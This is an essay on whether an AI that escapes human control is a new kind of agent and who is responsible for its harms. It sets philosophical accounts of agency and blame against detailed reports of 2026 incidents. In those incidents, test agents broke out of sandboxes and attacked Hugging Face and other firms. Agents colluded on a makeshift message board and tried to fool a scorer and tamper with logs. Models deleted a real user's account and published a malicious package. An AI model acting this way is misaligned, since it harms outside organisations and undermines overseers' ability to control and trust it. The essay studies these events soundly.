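# Whether an AI that escapes human control would be a new kind of agent, and who would be responsible for what it does

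## What escape, agency and responsibility mean

Some AI systems now write and run programs, search the internet and send messages as part of long tasks, without a person approving each step. The people in charge of such a system set limits on what it may do and where, and the system escapes when it acts outside those limits. Several systems did so in 2026 during security tests. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, points out that nobody has attributed those acts to anyone in particular, including the companies and the people who set up the tests.

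Suppose an escape went a good deal further than that, and the system did serious harm while beyond anyone's reach. One argument about such a case has two steps:

1. An AI system acting beyond anyone's control would be a different kind of agent from every agent so far: animals, people and organisations.
2. Because it would be a different kind of agent, moral responsibility for the harm it does would fall differently. Less of it, perhaps none, would fall on the people who built and ran the system, and some might fall on the system itself.

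Either step can fail without the other. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, describes a case that suggests how the second step could fail. An army officer arms a child soldier, who then kills civilians. Most people would hold the officer responsible for those deaths, since the officer knew that something like this might happen and could not control it once it began. If they are right, someone could say the same of a company that releases an AI system, however strange an agent the system turns out to be.

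The conclusion can also be true when the first step is false, so refuting that step does not show that responsibility stays where it was. Even if an escaped system is a machine much like other machines, its developer (the organisation that designed and trained it) might be blameless because nobody could have foreseen what the machine did.

Companies are a partial precedent for the law recognising a new kind of actor. A company owns property, makes contracts and goes to court in its own name, and *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) notes that companies, trusts and states have this legal standing without being conscious. But Fourie reports that philosophers still disagree about whether a company, despite its legal standing, can be morally responsible over and above its members.

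### Degrees of escape

A self-driving car that picks its own route has not escaped, since its owner gave it that job. In *Autonomy*, Wheeler calls such systems autonomous in a mild sense, because people hand them control of some task. For Wheeler, a fully autonomous agent would also arrive at its own plan of life and revise it in light of experience. A system can escape without full autonomy, because it can break through its limits while pursuing exactly the goal it was given by its operator, the person or organisation that set it running.

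Policy writers usually use the term "loss of control", which has no settled meaning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found that they conflict. A bill that two US senators introduced in 2025 applies the term to any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which, read literally, includes many ordinary software faults. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, reserves the term for systems outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", whereas the European Union's code of practice for AI developers does not imply that the loss is permanent. IST's *Q&A* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, treats control as lost when the operator can no longer prevent or constrain bad outcomes.

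Stix and colleagues propose their own scale, based on severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Deviations, the lowest level, cause some harm and are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control, the middle level, does great damage and is hard to contain. "Strict" loss of control is the highest level, with human extinction as the example. Officials who have to rank threats need a scale like this, but it is less useful for questions about blame, since nobody would be left to assign blame after human extinction.

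The grading used here depends on whether anyone can stop the system and whether anyone can say whose it is. It is only a working device and does not come from a published source. The examples are invented.

1. Someone can still stop the system. A coding agent under test finds a way onto the open internet and logs in to another company's server. An engineer notices the traffic and shuts the agent down.
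2. Nobody can stop the system, though its owner is known. A trading firm's agent copies itself onto rented computers in a dozen countries and pays the rent from its profits. The firm admits that the agent belongs to it, but its shutdown command no longer reaches the copies.
3. Nobody can stop the system and nobody can identify an owner. Ten years on, the trading firm has closed, its records are lost, and the copies have rewritten themselves so often that no one can match them to the original. They are now an ownerless system.

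The grading does not cover a program that has no owner but that any technician could delete. Such cases do occur, but they are an easier problem. A missing owner also does not show that nobody is responsible, since a responsible person may exist but not have been found. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates this with chewing gum stuck to your shoe, where whoever dropped it is to blame but is long gone.

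### What would count as a new kind of agent

An agent, in the broad sense, is something that acts in pursuit of goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability for AI agents, uses the word this way. Such agents behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs, but they need not want anything, or feel anything when they fail. On the stricter view that Fourie describes as standard, an agent must have beliefs and desires that cause its actions.

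A moral agent is an agent whose acts can be right or wrong and whom others can hold responsible for them. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally, whether or not anyone can hold it responsible. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) uses a phrase from the philosopher Shelly Kagan to say that such a being matters "in its own right, for its own sake". A dog, for example, is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Kicking a dog wrongs it, but a dog that bites someone has done nothing morally wrong, even if its owner has.

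Müller (2025), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that people normally assume every moral agent is also a moral patient, a being that can be wronged. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites Semler's argument that a being could have the core capacities of a moral agent without phenomenal consciousness, that is, without any experience. If Semler is right, and if only beings with experiences have interests, then a machine could be a moral agent without being a moral patient. Both conditions are controversial.

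The first step of the argument claims that an escaped system would be, in philosophers' terms, ontologically distinct from earlier agents. Ontology is the study of what kinds of things there are. The claim can be much stronger or weaker depending on what "distinct" means.

The weakest claim about an escaped AI system's novelty is that it would differ from existing agents in degree. In *Intellect* (reprinted 2020), which compares humans with other animals, the philosopher Mortimer Adler gives the example of two runways that differ in degree because one is longer. In the same way, an escaped system might be quicker than any person and harder to catch than any fugitive. A bolder claim is that the system would be a new combination of familiar traits. It might copy itself like a virus, plan like a person and hold money like a company.

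The boldest claim is that the system would differ in nature from earlier agents, meaning that it would have some property they lack altogether, as invertebrates lack backbones. Adler's test makes this claim harder to establish. He calls a difference in kind radical if no underlying difference of degree explains it, and superficial if one does. Ice, water and steam seem to differ in kind, since we can walk on one, swim in another and inhale the third, but the difference is superficial because the molecules are the same and only their motion varies. Adler believed that conceptual thought and free choice set humans radically apart, but he conceded that this difference would prove superficial if differences of degree between brains accounted for it. He would not offer even one example of a radical difference in the rest of nature, because he expected that someone would find an underlying difference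 of degree.

The phrase "new kind of agent" is best kept for a difference in nature. A change in a thing's relations to others is not, at least on its face, a change in its nature. For example, a dog whose owner has died becomes a stray but is still a dog.

A bolder claim about how distinct an escaped AI is probably does not have larger implications for responsibility. Children become adults gradually, yet we blame adults for things we would not blame children for. A being could also have a wholly new property that had no bearing on blame. Whichever reading of "distinct" is true, we still need a separate argument that the distinction affects responsibility.

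### Kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to show that the word "responsible" has several meanings. The captain is responsible for the safety of his ship, and after he drinks, he is responsible for its loss. *Hart on Responsibility* counts four senses in Hart's scheme: role, cause, liability and capacity. A slightly different division is more useful for escaped AI systems. It separates causing a harm, deserving blame for it, having to answer for it, being legally liable for it, and having had a duty to prevent it.

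*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates three of these with a laboratory accident. A fly gets into a scientist's eye, she stumbles and breaks a glass tube, and the poison inside kills several colleagues. She caused the deaths, but few people would condemn her. If she instead belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose, she causes the same deaths and is blameworthy for them. In both versions she had a duty, before anything went wrong, to check that the tubes had no cracks and that the room was properly sealed. A duty to prevent harm comes with a role and exists whether or not harm follows.

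*Legal and Moral Responsibility* (Duff, 2009) illustrates answerability with a damaged car. You come home to find your parked car badly damaged, and a neighbour tells you that he drove into it. You do not blame him yet, but you expect an explanation, and you could fairly object if he shrugged and walked off, even if the damage was not his fault. He may have a justification, such as swerving to avoid a small boy, though swerving to avoid a snail would not be enough. Or he may have an excuse, such as the steering breaking on a car he had maintained carefully. In both cases he accepts that the damage is his to explain and shows that he is not at fault. Duff thinks that in ordinary moral life people must answer in this way even for pure accidents.

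The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry distinguishes excuses like these from exemptions. Others can still reasonably demand proper regard from someone with an excuse, but not from a small child, who is therefore exempt. Whether an AI system could have an excuse, rather than being permanently exempt, depends on whether it could be a moral agent.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or to be punished, and it can exist without blame. The word has only this legal sense here, though Duff also uses it for being open to moral blame. In English law, a person who causes polluting matter to enter protected waters commits an offence even if he did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that he was doing so. This is an example of strict liability, under which taking all reasonable care is no defence. Duff considers such convictions unjust because a conviction condemns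 the person as a wrongdoer as well as imposing a burden.

The runaway trading agent shows how a party can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose one of its copies drains a hospital's bank account. The agent caused the loss directly, and the firm that built it caused the loss indirectly. The hospital can demand an explanation from the firm. A court might make the firm pay no matter how careful it had been, and the company that rents out the computers might have had a duty to watch for such activity. None of this settles whether anyone deserves blame. When philosophers speak of a responsibility gap in connection with autonomous machines, they mean that no one deserves blame for what the machine did.

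### Control and knowledge

On the classical account, which Duff traces back to Aristotle, a person deserves blame for a harm only if they had control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. In Duff's example, I knock over a valuable vase while walking down your hall, and it breaks. I am not to blame if a child rushed past and knocked me into it, because I had no control. I am also not to blame if you had just put the vase behind a door that I then opened, because I had no way of knowing it was there.

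Ignorance does not excuse someone who should have known better. A driver who runs a red light cannot plead ignorance of the rule, because drivers have a duty to learn it. Philosophers disagree about how far this principle extends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman hold that ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from something the person did while knowing it to be wrong. Others think it is enough that the person could reasonably have been expected to find out. The two views may well lead to different conclusions about a developer who never thought of testing for the behaviour that later did the damage.

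Some philosophers reject the control condition and ask only whether an act reflects the person's own judgments and attitudes. For those who keep it, the hard question is when a person must have had control. In Duff's paper, a driver who has a seizure they could not have foreseen is not really acting at all when the cars collide. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a driver who has epilepsy, knows the risk, drives anyway and seriously injures a cyclist during a seizure. Neither driver has any control at the moment of impact, but the chapter holds the second responsible because that driver knew the danger and controlled the decision to get into the car. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for blaming someone for a later, uncontrolled harm because of an earlier choice that the person did control. Tracing also covers people who drink until they no longer know what they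 are doing.

"Loss of control" in the policy writers' sense therefore does not settle whether the control condition fails. A developer whose system has escaped is like a driver who has lost control of a car, in that we can still ask what the developer controlled and knew when it chose to build and release the system. Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow, the philosophers most closely associated with the responsibility gap, think this earlier control and knowledge are not enough. They hold that a person is responsible for where a process leads only if they keep control over it once it is under way.

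## What happened when AI systems left their test environments in 2026

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can break into computers. They turn off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, so that the test measures the model's full ability, and they rely on a sealed environment, called a sandbox, to keep it away from real systems. In 2026, models from several companies escaped their sandboxes, or were in sandboxes that were not sealed, and broke into the systems of outside organisations. In their accounts, the companies use "agent" to mean one running copy of a model with its own task, so a single model can run as thousands of agents.

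### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models before the incident. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

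OpenAI meant the agents to work offline and alone, but they all fetched software from the same internal store. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task began leaving messages there, and other agents found them. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used the store as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved. Three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, the evaluation organisation that led the work with Redwood Research.

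Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, and they could have submitted it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that an automatic scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. According to METR, hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways to fool such a check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

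One of those efforts led the agents to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they hoped to find records showing how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and by the afternoon of 11 July about 700 agents had joined an attack on the company. They ran their own commands on its servers and took some private data and many internal credentials. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI found out only on 20 July, while investigating an alarm about its own research systems, which other agents had meanwhile broken into.

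METR's account is the most independent one available, but OpenAI chose the period under study and could remove non-public information. The researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable. They also could not question the model mainly responsible, an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

### Anthropic's four incidents

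OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations. The company found a fourth in August. In September it published a much longer assessment, which puts the total at seven runs in four incidents.

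All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside firm. In each, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told each model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude only had to use that connection, whereas OpenAI's agents had to exploit unknown flaws to get out.

In four of the seven runs, the model Opus 4.7 failed to find its flag and came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded user records from the company's website, and in one run it deleted a user's account. Mythos 5, a more capable model, published a malicious package on the public site from which most Python programmers install software. It spent most of the session getting an account there, and at one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside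 systems installed the package within the hour. All of them were probably security firms' scanners, and one leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter its firm's database.

The third incident began when an automatic timer switched off the target that an internal research model was attacking. The model looked for the target elsewhere, decided that the internet it had reached was a complete replica, and broke into a stranger's system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. In the fourth, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, making the task impossible. It tried to quit, but another configuration error had disabled the quit command. It tried to quit seven more times during the run and meanwhile broke into someone else's machine.

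The objection that these were not escapes has some force for the models' first step onto the internet. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, which described their surroundings, but nobody had told them to stay off the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase such limits as instructions. The objection is much weaker for what the models did next, because an exercise about a fictional company does not give them permission to delete a real customer's account.

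Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### Whose goals the agents pursued

Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task in any of the seven runs. The models did not work with other agents or try to hide what they had done. Even the search for cryptocurrency was meant to help find the flag, since the money was to buy a phone number, which would be used to get an email address and then open an account on the software site.

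The Hugging Face attack is harder to interpret. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously while it worked out what it could do. The agents could all share the attack's purpose of getting a pass from the scorer. If that were the only purpose, the message board would only have been a way to pool effort on the tasks that OpenAI had set.

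But some agents sacrificed their own chances of success to help the others. METR describes experiments that were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them but give the other agents useful information. One leading agent appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little working time left and pressed them to volunteer. One recruiter argued to such an agent that its score was already lost because it had seen its flag illegitimately, but that the experiment's result could save hundreds of others. OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and sought access and credentials that might be useful to the "collective".

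Nobody at OpenAI had told any agent to help other agents pass the test. In that sense the agents pursued a goal that no human had given them, and OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another among the causes of the incident. The goal still had a traceable origin. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate with other copies through an approved tool, and it believes this habit spread to situations where the tool was switched off. Wheeler's full autonomy also requires an agent to have its own plan of life. Helping other agents pass a test is far less than that, and the agents' larger purpose was still to pass ExploitGym.

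Some agents tried to deceive a scorer they imagined was grading them. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents it studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small tests. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three researchers, adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

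### Whether reasons made a difference

Many philosophers think that only a being that can recognise reasons and act on them can deserve blame, so it matters whether these models would have stopped if given a good reason to. Anthropic tested this by replaying the incidents. Its researchers cut the record of a run at a chosen moment, changed the model's input, and let the model continue from there many times.

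Prohibiting access changed Opus 4.7's behavior far more than adding evidence that the company was real, which the model had already noticed. In unaltered replays, it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time, counting everything from reading pages to changing data. Adding a registration record that showed a business several years old barely changed the rate (67%). When the researchers added a banner to the site saying that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and nearly all of that was reading. When a note from the operator prohibited access, the rate was zero.

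Opus 4.7 questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays without being asked. When the researchers asked whether it was authorised, it said yes three times out of four. When they then asked who had authorised it, it answered every time that nobody had.

Mythos 5 was much harder to dissuade. Just before it committed to publishing the package, the researchers added signs that it was on the real internet. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead in about 45% of cases with or without the new evidence. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by its planned route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

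Reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope also worked, but the effect faded quickly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since then. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity influences it more than what it was told does.

The internal research model had looked like the best behaved of the three because it stopped on its own. The replays suggest that this was partly luck. When restarted from the point where it had originally backed off, it backed off again within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. It always stopped when the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the company was real. When the instructions said that it could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. Together with the early Opus 4.6's eight attempts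 to quit, that result suggests that the lack of a working exit was a large part of the explanation.

There are no comparable experiments on the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, only its written record. In that record, agents recognised reasons against what they were doing and often did not act on them. METR found that over 90% of the agents already established on the message board joined the attack, although they realised that it was unethical and outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because nobody had asked it to attack Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Others refused outright. One read the board, called the activity "clearly unethical" and left, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. These agents had much the same training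 and very similar tasks, so whether they acted on such reasons seems to have depended a good deal on what they had just read.

Newer models do better, at least in simulation. Anthropic simulated the incidents and counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, while its successors did so less often, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an AI system directing the scenes was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly said that something about the scene was fake. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than the rates, and neither shows how the newer models would act on a real network that they mistook for a simulated one.

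### Why Anthropic changed its account

In July Anthropic described its three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay more in the test set-up than in what the models were disposed to do. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were part of the exercise. At the end of August Anthropic still blamed its operational security but added two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The September assessment still identifies both faults. It also says that Anthropic, which had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents, should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

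The replays described above helped change its mind, and so did a comparison in which the researchers took the outputs Mythos 5 had seen during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its steps. The model could evidently recognize output from real systems, but something about the situation kept it from doing so.

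Mythos 5's answers to questions supported the same conclusion. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read, and 13% of the time otherwise. When it admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or cut back 7% of the time. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew it was being misleading, and Anthropic considers the hints from its tools for inspecting a model's internal activity to be weak.

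The revision matters for blame because an honest mistake can excuse an action, but usually not if someone made the mistake because it was convenient. A stuntman who smashes a real shop's window, thinking it is part of the film set, may well have an excuse. His excuse is weak if he saw customers inside and told himself they must be extras. Mythos 5 did something close to this when it took the scanners installing its package for scripted actors in the exercise. The July account treated the mistake as innocent, which would have settled too early the separate question of whether a model can make excuses in the sense that a stuntman can.

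All these figures come from the company that built the models. METR's August report covers only the OpenAI incident. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents as well. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, can be extended if both sides agree, and gives METR access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

### What the companies said about their own fault

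OpenAI says the incident should never have occurred and lists several ways it could have prevented it. As early as late May, one of its teams had seen an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet when it should not have. On 27 June an alert led staff to a similar board in an ExploitGym run, but according to OpenAI's technical report, they advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents' activity then crashed the shared software store on 4 July. The people who handled the crash inadvertently wiped the board when they rebuilt the store, without understanding what it had been for, and testing resumed on 7 July.

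OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Its training had also made the problem worse, because it sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for probing the systems around them.

Anthropic said in its July statement that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It explained that it reviews failures without assigning blame, so it was accepting the work of repair while leaving open who was at fault. The September assessment is more specific. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task. It released the other version, which employees found much more usable. The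 company now says that leaving the exercises out was a mistake, made on imperfect information, and that it probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

Both companies have given the kind of explanation that Duff's neighbour owes for the damaged car, and both admit to failures in their duty to prevent harm. But admitting that they failed to prevent the break-ins does not mean accepting that they committed them, so Fourie's observation that nobody has attributed the break-ins themselves to anyone still holds.

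### Could anyone have stopped them?

These were all first-degree escapes on the grading used here, because the developers could still stop the models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face planted programs on outside machines, but the models giving the orders ran on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs soon after the alarm of 19 July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with that family of models and had locked away the files that the models run from, although it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. It ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. It says Claude did not copy itself out of the test environment in any of the three incidents Anthropic had found by then.

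The ability to stop a system is of little use to people who don't know it needs stopping. OpenAI could have ended the attack on Hugging Face at any time, but it learned of its part in the attack only a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Nobody stopped any of Anthropic's seven runs, which ended when the session timed out, the computing budget ran out, the target stopped responding or, in one case, the model stopped trying. The earliest run took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

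## What makes something an agent, and what escape would change

OpenAI and Anthropic use "agent" as an engineering term for a running copy of a model, which leaves open whether the copy is an agent in any sense that could matter for blame. Philosophers have proposed several tests of agency, and whether bacteria, dogs and computer programs count as agents depends on the test. Some are based only on what a thing does, while others also require, for example, an intention behind the act or a life that the act helps to sustain. If escape turned an AI system into a new kind of agent, we would expect its result on at least one of these tests to change.

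### Agency as a pattern of behaviour

One of the most influential tests for machines comes from Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They wanted a definition that did not depend on whether a machine has mental states, and they settled on three criteria. An agent is interactive, meaning that it changes state in response to a stimulus. It is autonomous, meaning that it can also change state without one. And it is adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules that take it from one state to the next. (Floridi has since gone further and described AI as a distinct form of agency, according to *A Criminology of Machines* (2025).)

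Floridi and Sanders add that whether something counts as an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features an observer chooses to look at. For example, if a thermostat has a hidden timer, someone who sees only the dial and the boiler will think the heating came on at six without any stimulus, while someone who can see the timer will think the thermostat responded to a signal. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, applies the idea to a user's and a designer's view of the same system. If a fixed table of rules controls the system, the designer can see a difference from a human agent that the user may miss. Escape would not change that table, though it might leave nobody able to take the designer's view.

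The three criteria do not mention goals, as *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) points out, and they seem to include things that hardly anyone would call agents. The counterexample in Figà-Talamanca's *From AI to Octopi and Back* is an octopus's tentacle. About three-fifths of the animal's nervous system lies in its tentacles, and a severed one keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. When an octopus brings food to its mouth, nerves in the tentacle, not the brain, determine where it bends. A tentacle reacts to its surroundings, moves without orders from the brain and stores learned patterns of movement, so it meets all three criteria. But if a severed tentacle curled around a piece of food in the same way, we could not tell whether it was fetching the food or only twitching. The movement counts as fetching because of what the whole octopus is doing. Figà-Talamanca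 thinks AI systems are in the same position, since what the software in a self-driving car does counts as driving only because somebody wanted to go somewhere.

This argument is weaker once a system has escaped. Nobody is using the runaway trading agent, yet an observer could still see that it makes trades and pays the rent on its computers with the proceeds. But Figà-Talamanca also requires an agent to generate the goals it pursues. The trading agent doesn't, because the firm gave it the goal of making money. This requirement may be too strict. Breeders gave sheepdogs much of their urge to herd, and we don't think that makes the dogs any less agents.

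Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, starts from goals and does not look for a single pass mark. Instead, Dung gives each system a profile with five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness. A system has goals, in a minimal sense, if we can predict or explain its behaviour better by supposing that it does. A chess program passes. A pocket calculator fails, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out. A high score requires the system to compare the expected value of different outcomes, and not just repeat whatever has worked before.
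- Autonomy. An autonomous system starts acting without a prompt, as animals do. It scores higher the more its behaviour comes from learning and the less from its designer.
- Efficacy, or direct effect on the world. The score is low if a person supervises and corrects the system, and high if it can achieve its goals in the physical world without human help or monitoring.
- Planning. The system has learned that some results are worth having only as steps toward others, and it can follow such steps over a long period.
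- Intentionality, or acting for reasons. Dung proposes that it is enough to have beliefs and to be able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them.

Goal-directedness is the only dimension on which every agent must score above zero. Consciousness is not one of the dimensions, and Dung leaves open whether a being without it could in fact score highly on all of them. On this account, one system has strictly more agency than another when it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one.

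*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025, updated July 2026) gives a similar profile, made up of seven capacities. An agent represents its surroundings, has goals, expects some actions to turn out better than others, chooses between them, makes plans, learns from its mistakes, and does all this more or less without outside control. A light switch with a motion sensor has hardly any of these capacities. A sponge larva, which swims toward light and finds a place on the reef to settle, has a few, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. Chai and Railton are willing to call the larva and the vacuum cleaner agents as long as we keep their limits in mind.

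Chai and Railton find that people and AI agents differ in where their final goals come from. People revise their final goals as well as the steps toward them. For now, an AI agent mostly gets its final goal from its operator and chooses only the steps. Chai and Railton do not think this dependence is essential to being an agent, and they can imagine AI assistants that accumulate their own resources and keep offering services with no human in control. They also point out that evolution gave humans sociable dispositions, while AI agents have had no such preparation for living among others.

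### Agency as intention

Many philosophers would deny that a vacuum cleaner acts at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry describes a standard account in which an agent is a being that can act intentionally. It acts intentionally when mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause its behaviour in the right way. An agent can also do things it didn't intend. If you turn on a light and alert a burglar you didn't know was there, you still alerted the burglar, because you turned on the light on purpose. The same would apply to Opus 4.7, the Anthropic model that took data from a real company while looking for its flag. If the model had any intentions, taking the data was its act, even if it meant only to find the flag.

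Whether Mythos 5 had intentions depends on what intentions are. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may attribute beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour we can predict better by doing so. Present-day AI agents easily pass that test. Most defenders of the standard account also require internal states that represent the world and cause the behaviour. Mythos 5 is hard to judge by that standard because new evidence in Anthropic's replays changed what it wrote about its target but not how often it went ahead. If it had a belief about its target, either the belief differed from what it wrote or the belief had little effect on what it did.

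Donald Davidson, who did much to establish the standard account, held that only humans have the necessary attitudes, because having them requires language. This requirement rules out dogs but not a system that writes fluent English, although such a system could still lack whatever else an intention requires.

### Agency as staying alive

Enactivist philosophers, who think that minds grow out of the way living things deal with their surroundings, use a bacterium as their basic example of an agent. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) describe how it swims toward nutrients and away from poisons, constantly adjusting its course. Its movements have a purpose because they serve its own survival, and it need not be conscious of anything.

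*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) sets three conditions for this sort of agency and applies them to language models. First, an agent must be an individual, meaning that its own activity produces it, as a living body's does. A language model's activity does not produce the model or even directly affect it. Second, an agent must generate its own norms or goals, which a language model does not do. Third, an agent must be the source of its interactions with the world, a condition that Barandiaran and Almendros think language models partly meet.

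Some enactivists also require precariousness, meaning that an agent's continued existence is uncertain and that this makes a difference to it. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) classes persistently running AI assistants as lacking it. Homeostatic agents, artificial systems that work to keep internal quantities within safe limits, count as having it. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a living thing can do well or badly by its own standards, because some things help it survive and others threaten it, whereas a language model has to rely on outside signals to evaluate its output.

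Formosa and colleagues describe current AI systems as purely reactive and unable to adapt to new situations. That is hard to reconcile with how agents behaved in July 2026, when they turned a software store into a message board and recruited one another for experiments. The point about survival holds up better, since Anthropic's models seem to have pursued only their assigned tasks.

### A thermostat, a dog and an AI agent before and after escape

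The runaway trading agent can serve as the test case. Before it escapes, it runs on the firm's computers, engineers watch its trades and can halt it, and the firm pays its bills. After its second-degree escape, its copies pay their own bills and the firm can no longer stop them. Suppose nothing else changes, so the copies run the same model and pursue the same goal. The entries below apply each account's definitions to cases the account itself did not score, and some entries are open to argument.

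| Test | Plain thermostat | Dog | AI agent under supervision | Same agent after escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders: responds to stimuli | yes | yes | yes | no change |
| Changes state without a stimulus | no | yes | yes, once started | no change |
| Changes its own rules | no | yes | yes to a user, no to a designer who sees a fixed model | no change |
| Dung: goal-directedness | borderline | yes | yes | no change |
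| Autonomy | minimal at most | high | moderate | no change |
| Direct effect on the world | yes, if it has a goal at all | high | low, because people monitor it | rises |
| Planning | none | some | a good deal | no change |
| Acting for reasons | no | disputed | disputed | no change |
| Chai and Railton: the six capacities from representation to learning | almost none | yes | yes, to varying degrees | no change |
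| Using them without outside control | almost nothing to use | largely | partly | rises |
| Standard account: intentions that cause action | no | disputed | disputed | no change |
| Barandiaran and Almendros: is the product of its own activity | no | yes | no | disputed |
| Generates its own goals | no | yes | no | no change |
| Is the source of its dealings with the world | no | yes | partly | rises |
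| *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*: precariousness | no | yes | no | disputed |

Ten of the fifteen lines stay the same. The three that clearly rise all depend on what other people can do to the agent, and even these rises are smaller than they seem. Dung gives a low efficacy score to a system that people supervise and correct, so the score rises when they no longer can. But Dung also measures efficacy by how much a system needs a person in the loop. If the trading agent could have managed alone from the start, the escape only gave it the opportunity to use an ability it already had. On the first reading, the escaped agent has more agency than the supervised one by Dung's strict rule for comparing systems, while on the second it has exactly as much. On either reading, it has no kind of agency that the supervised agent lacked.

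Freedom from supervision does not by itself make something a new kind of agent. A thermostat in an abandoned house may run for years without anyone monitoring or correcting it, but it stays the same kind of thing. A dog that slips its lead is a closer comparison, because it has abilities that it can now use as it likes. The dog gains in much the same respects as the trading agent does, without becoming a different kind of agent.

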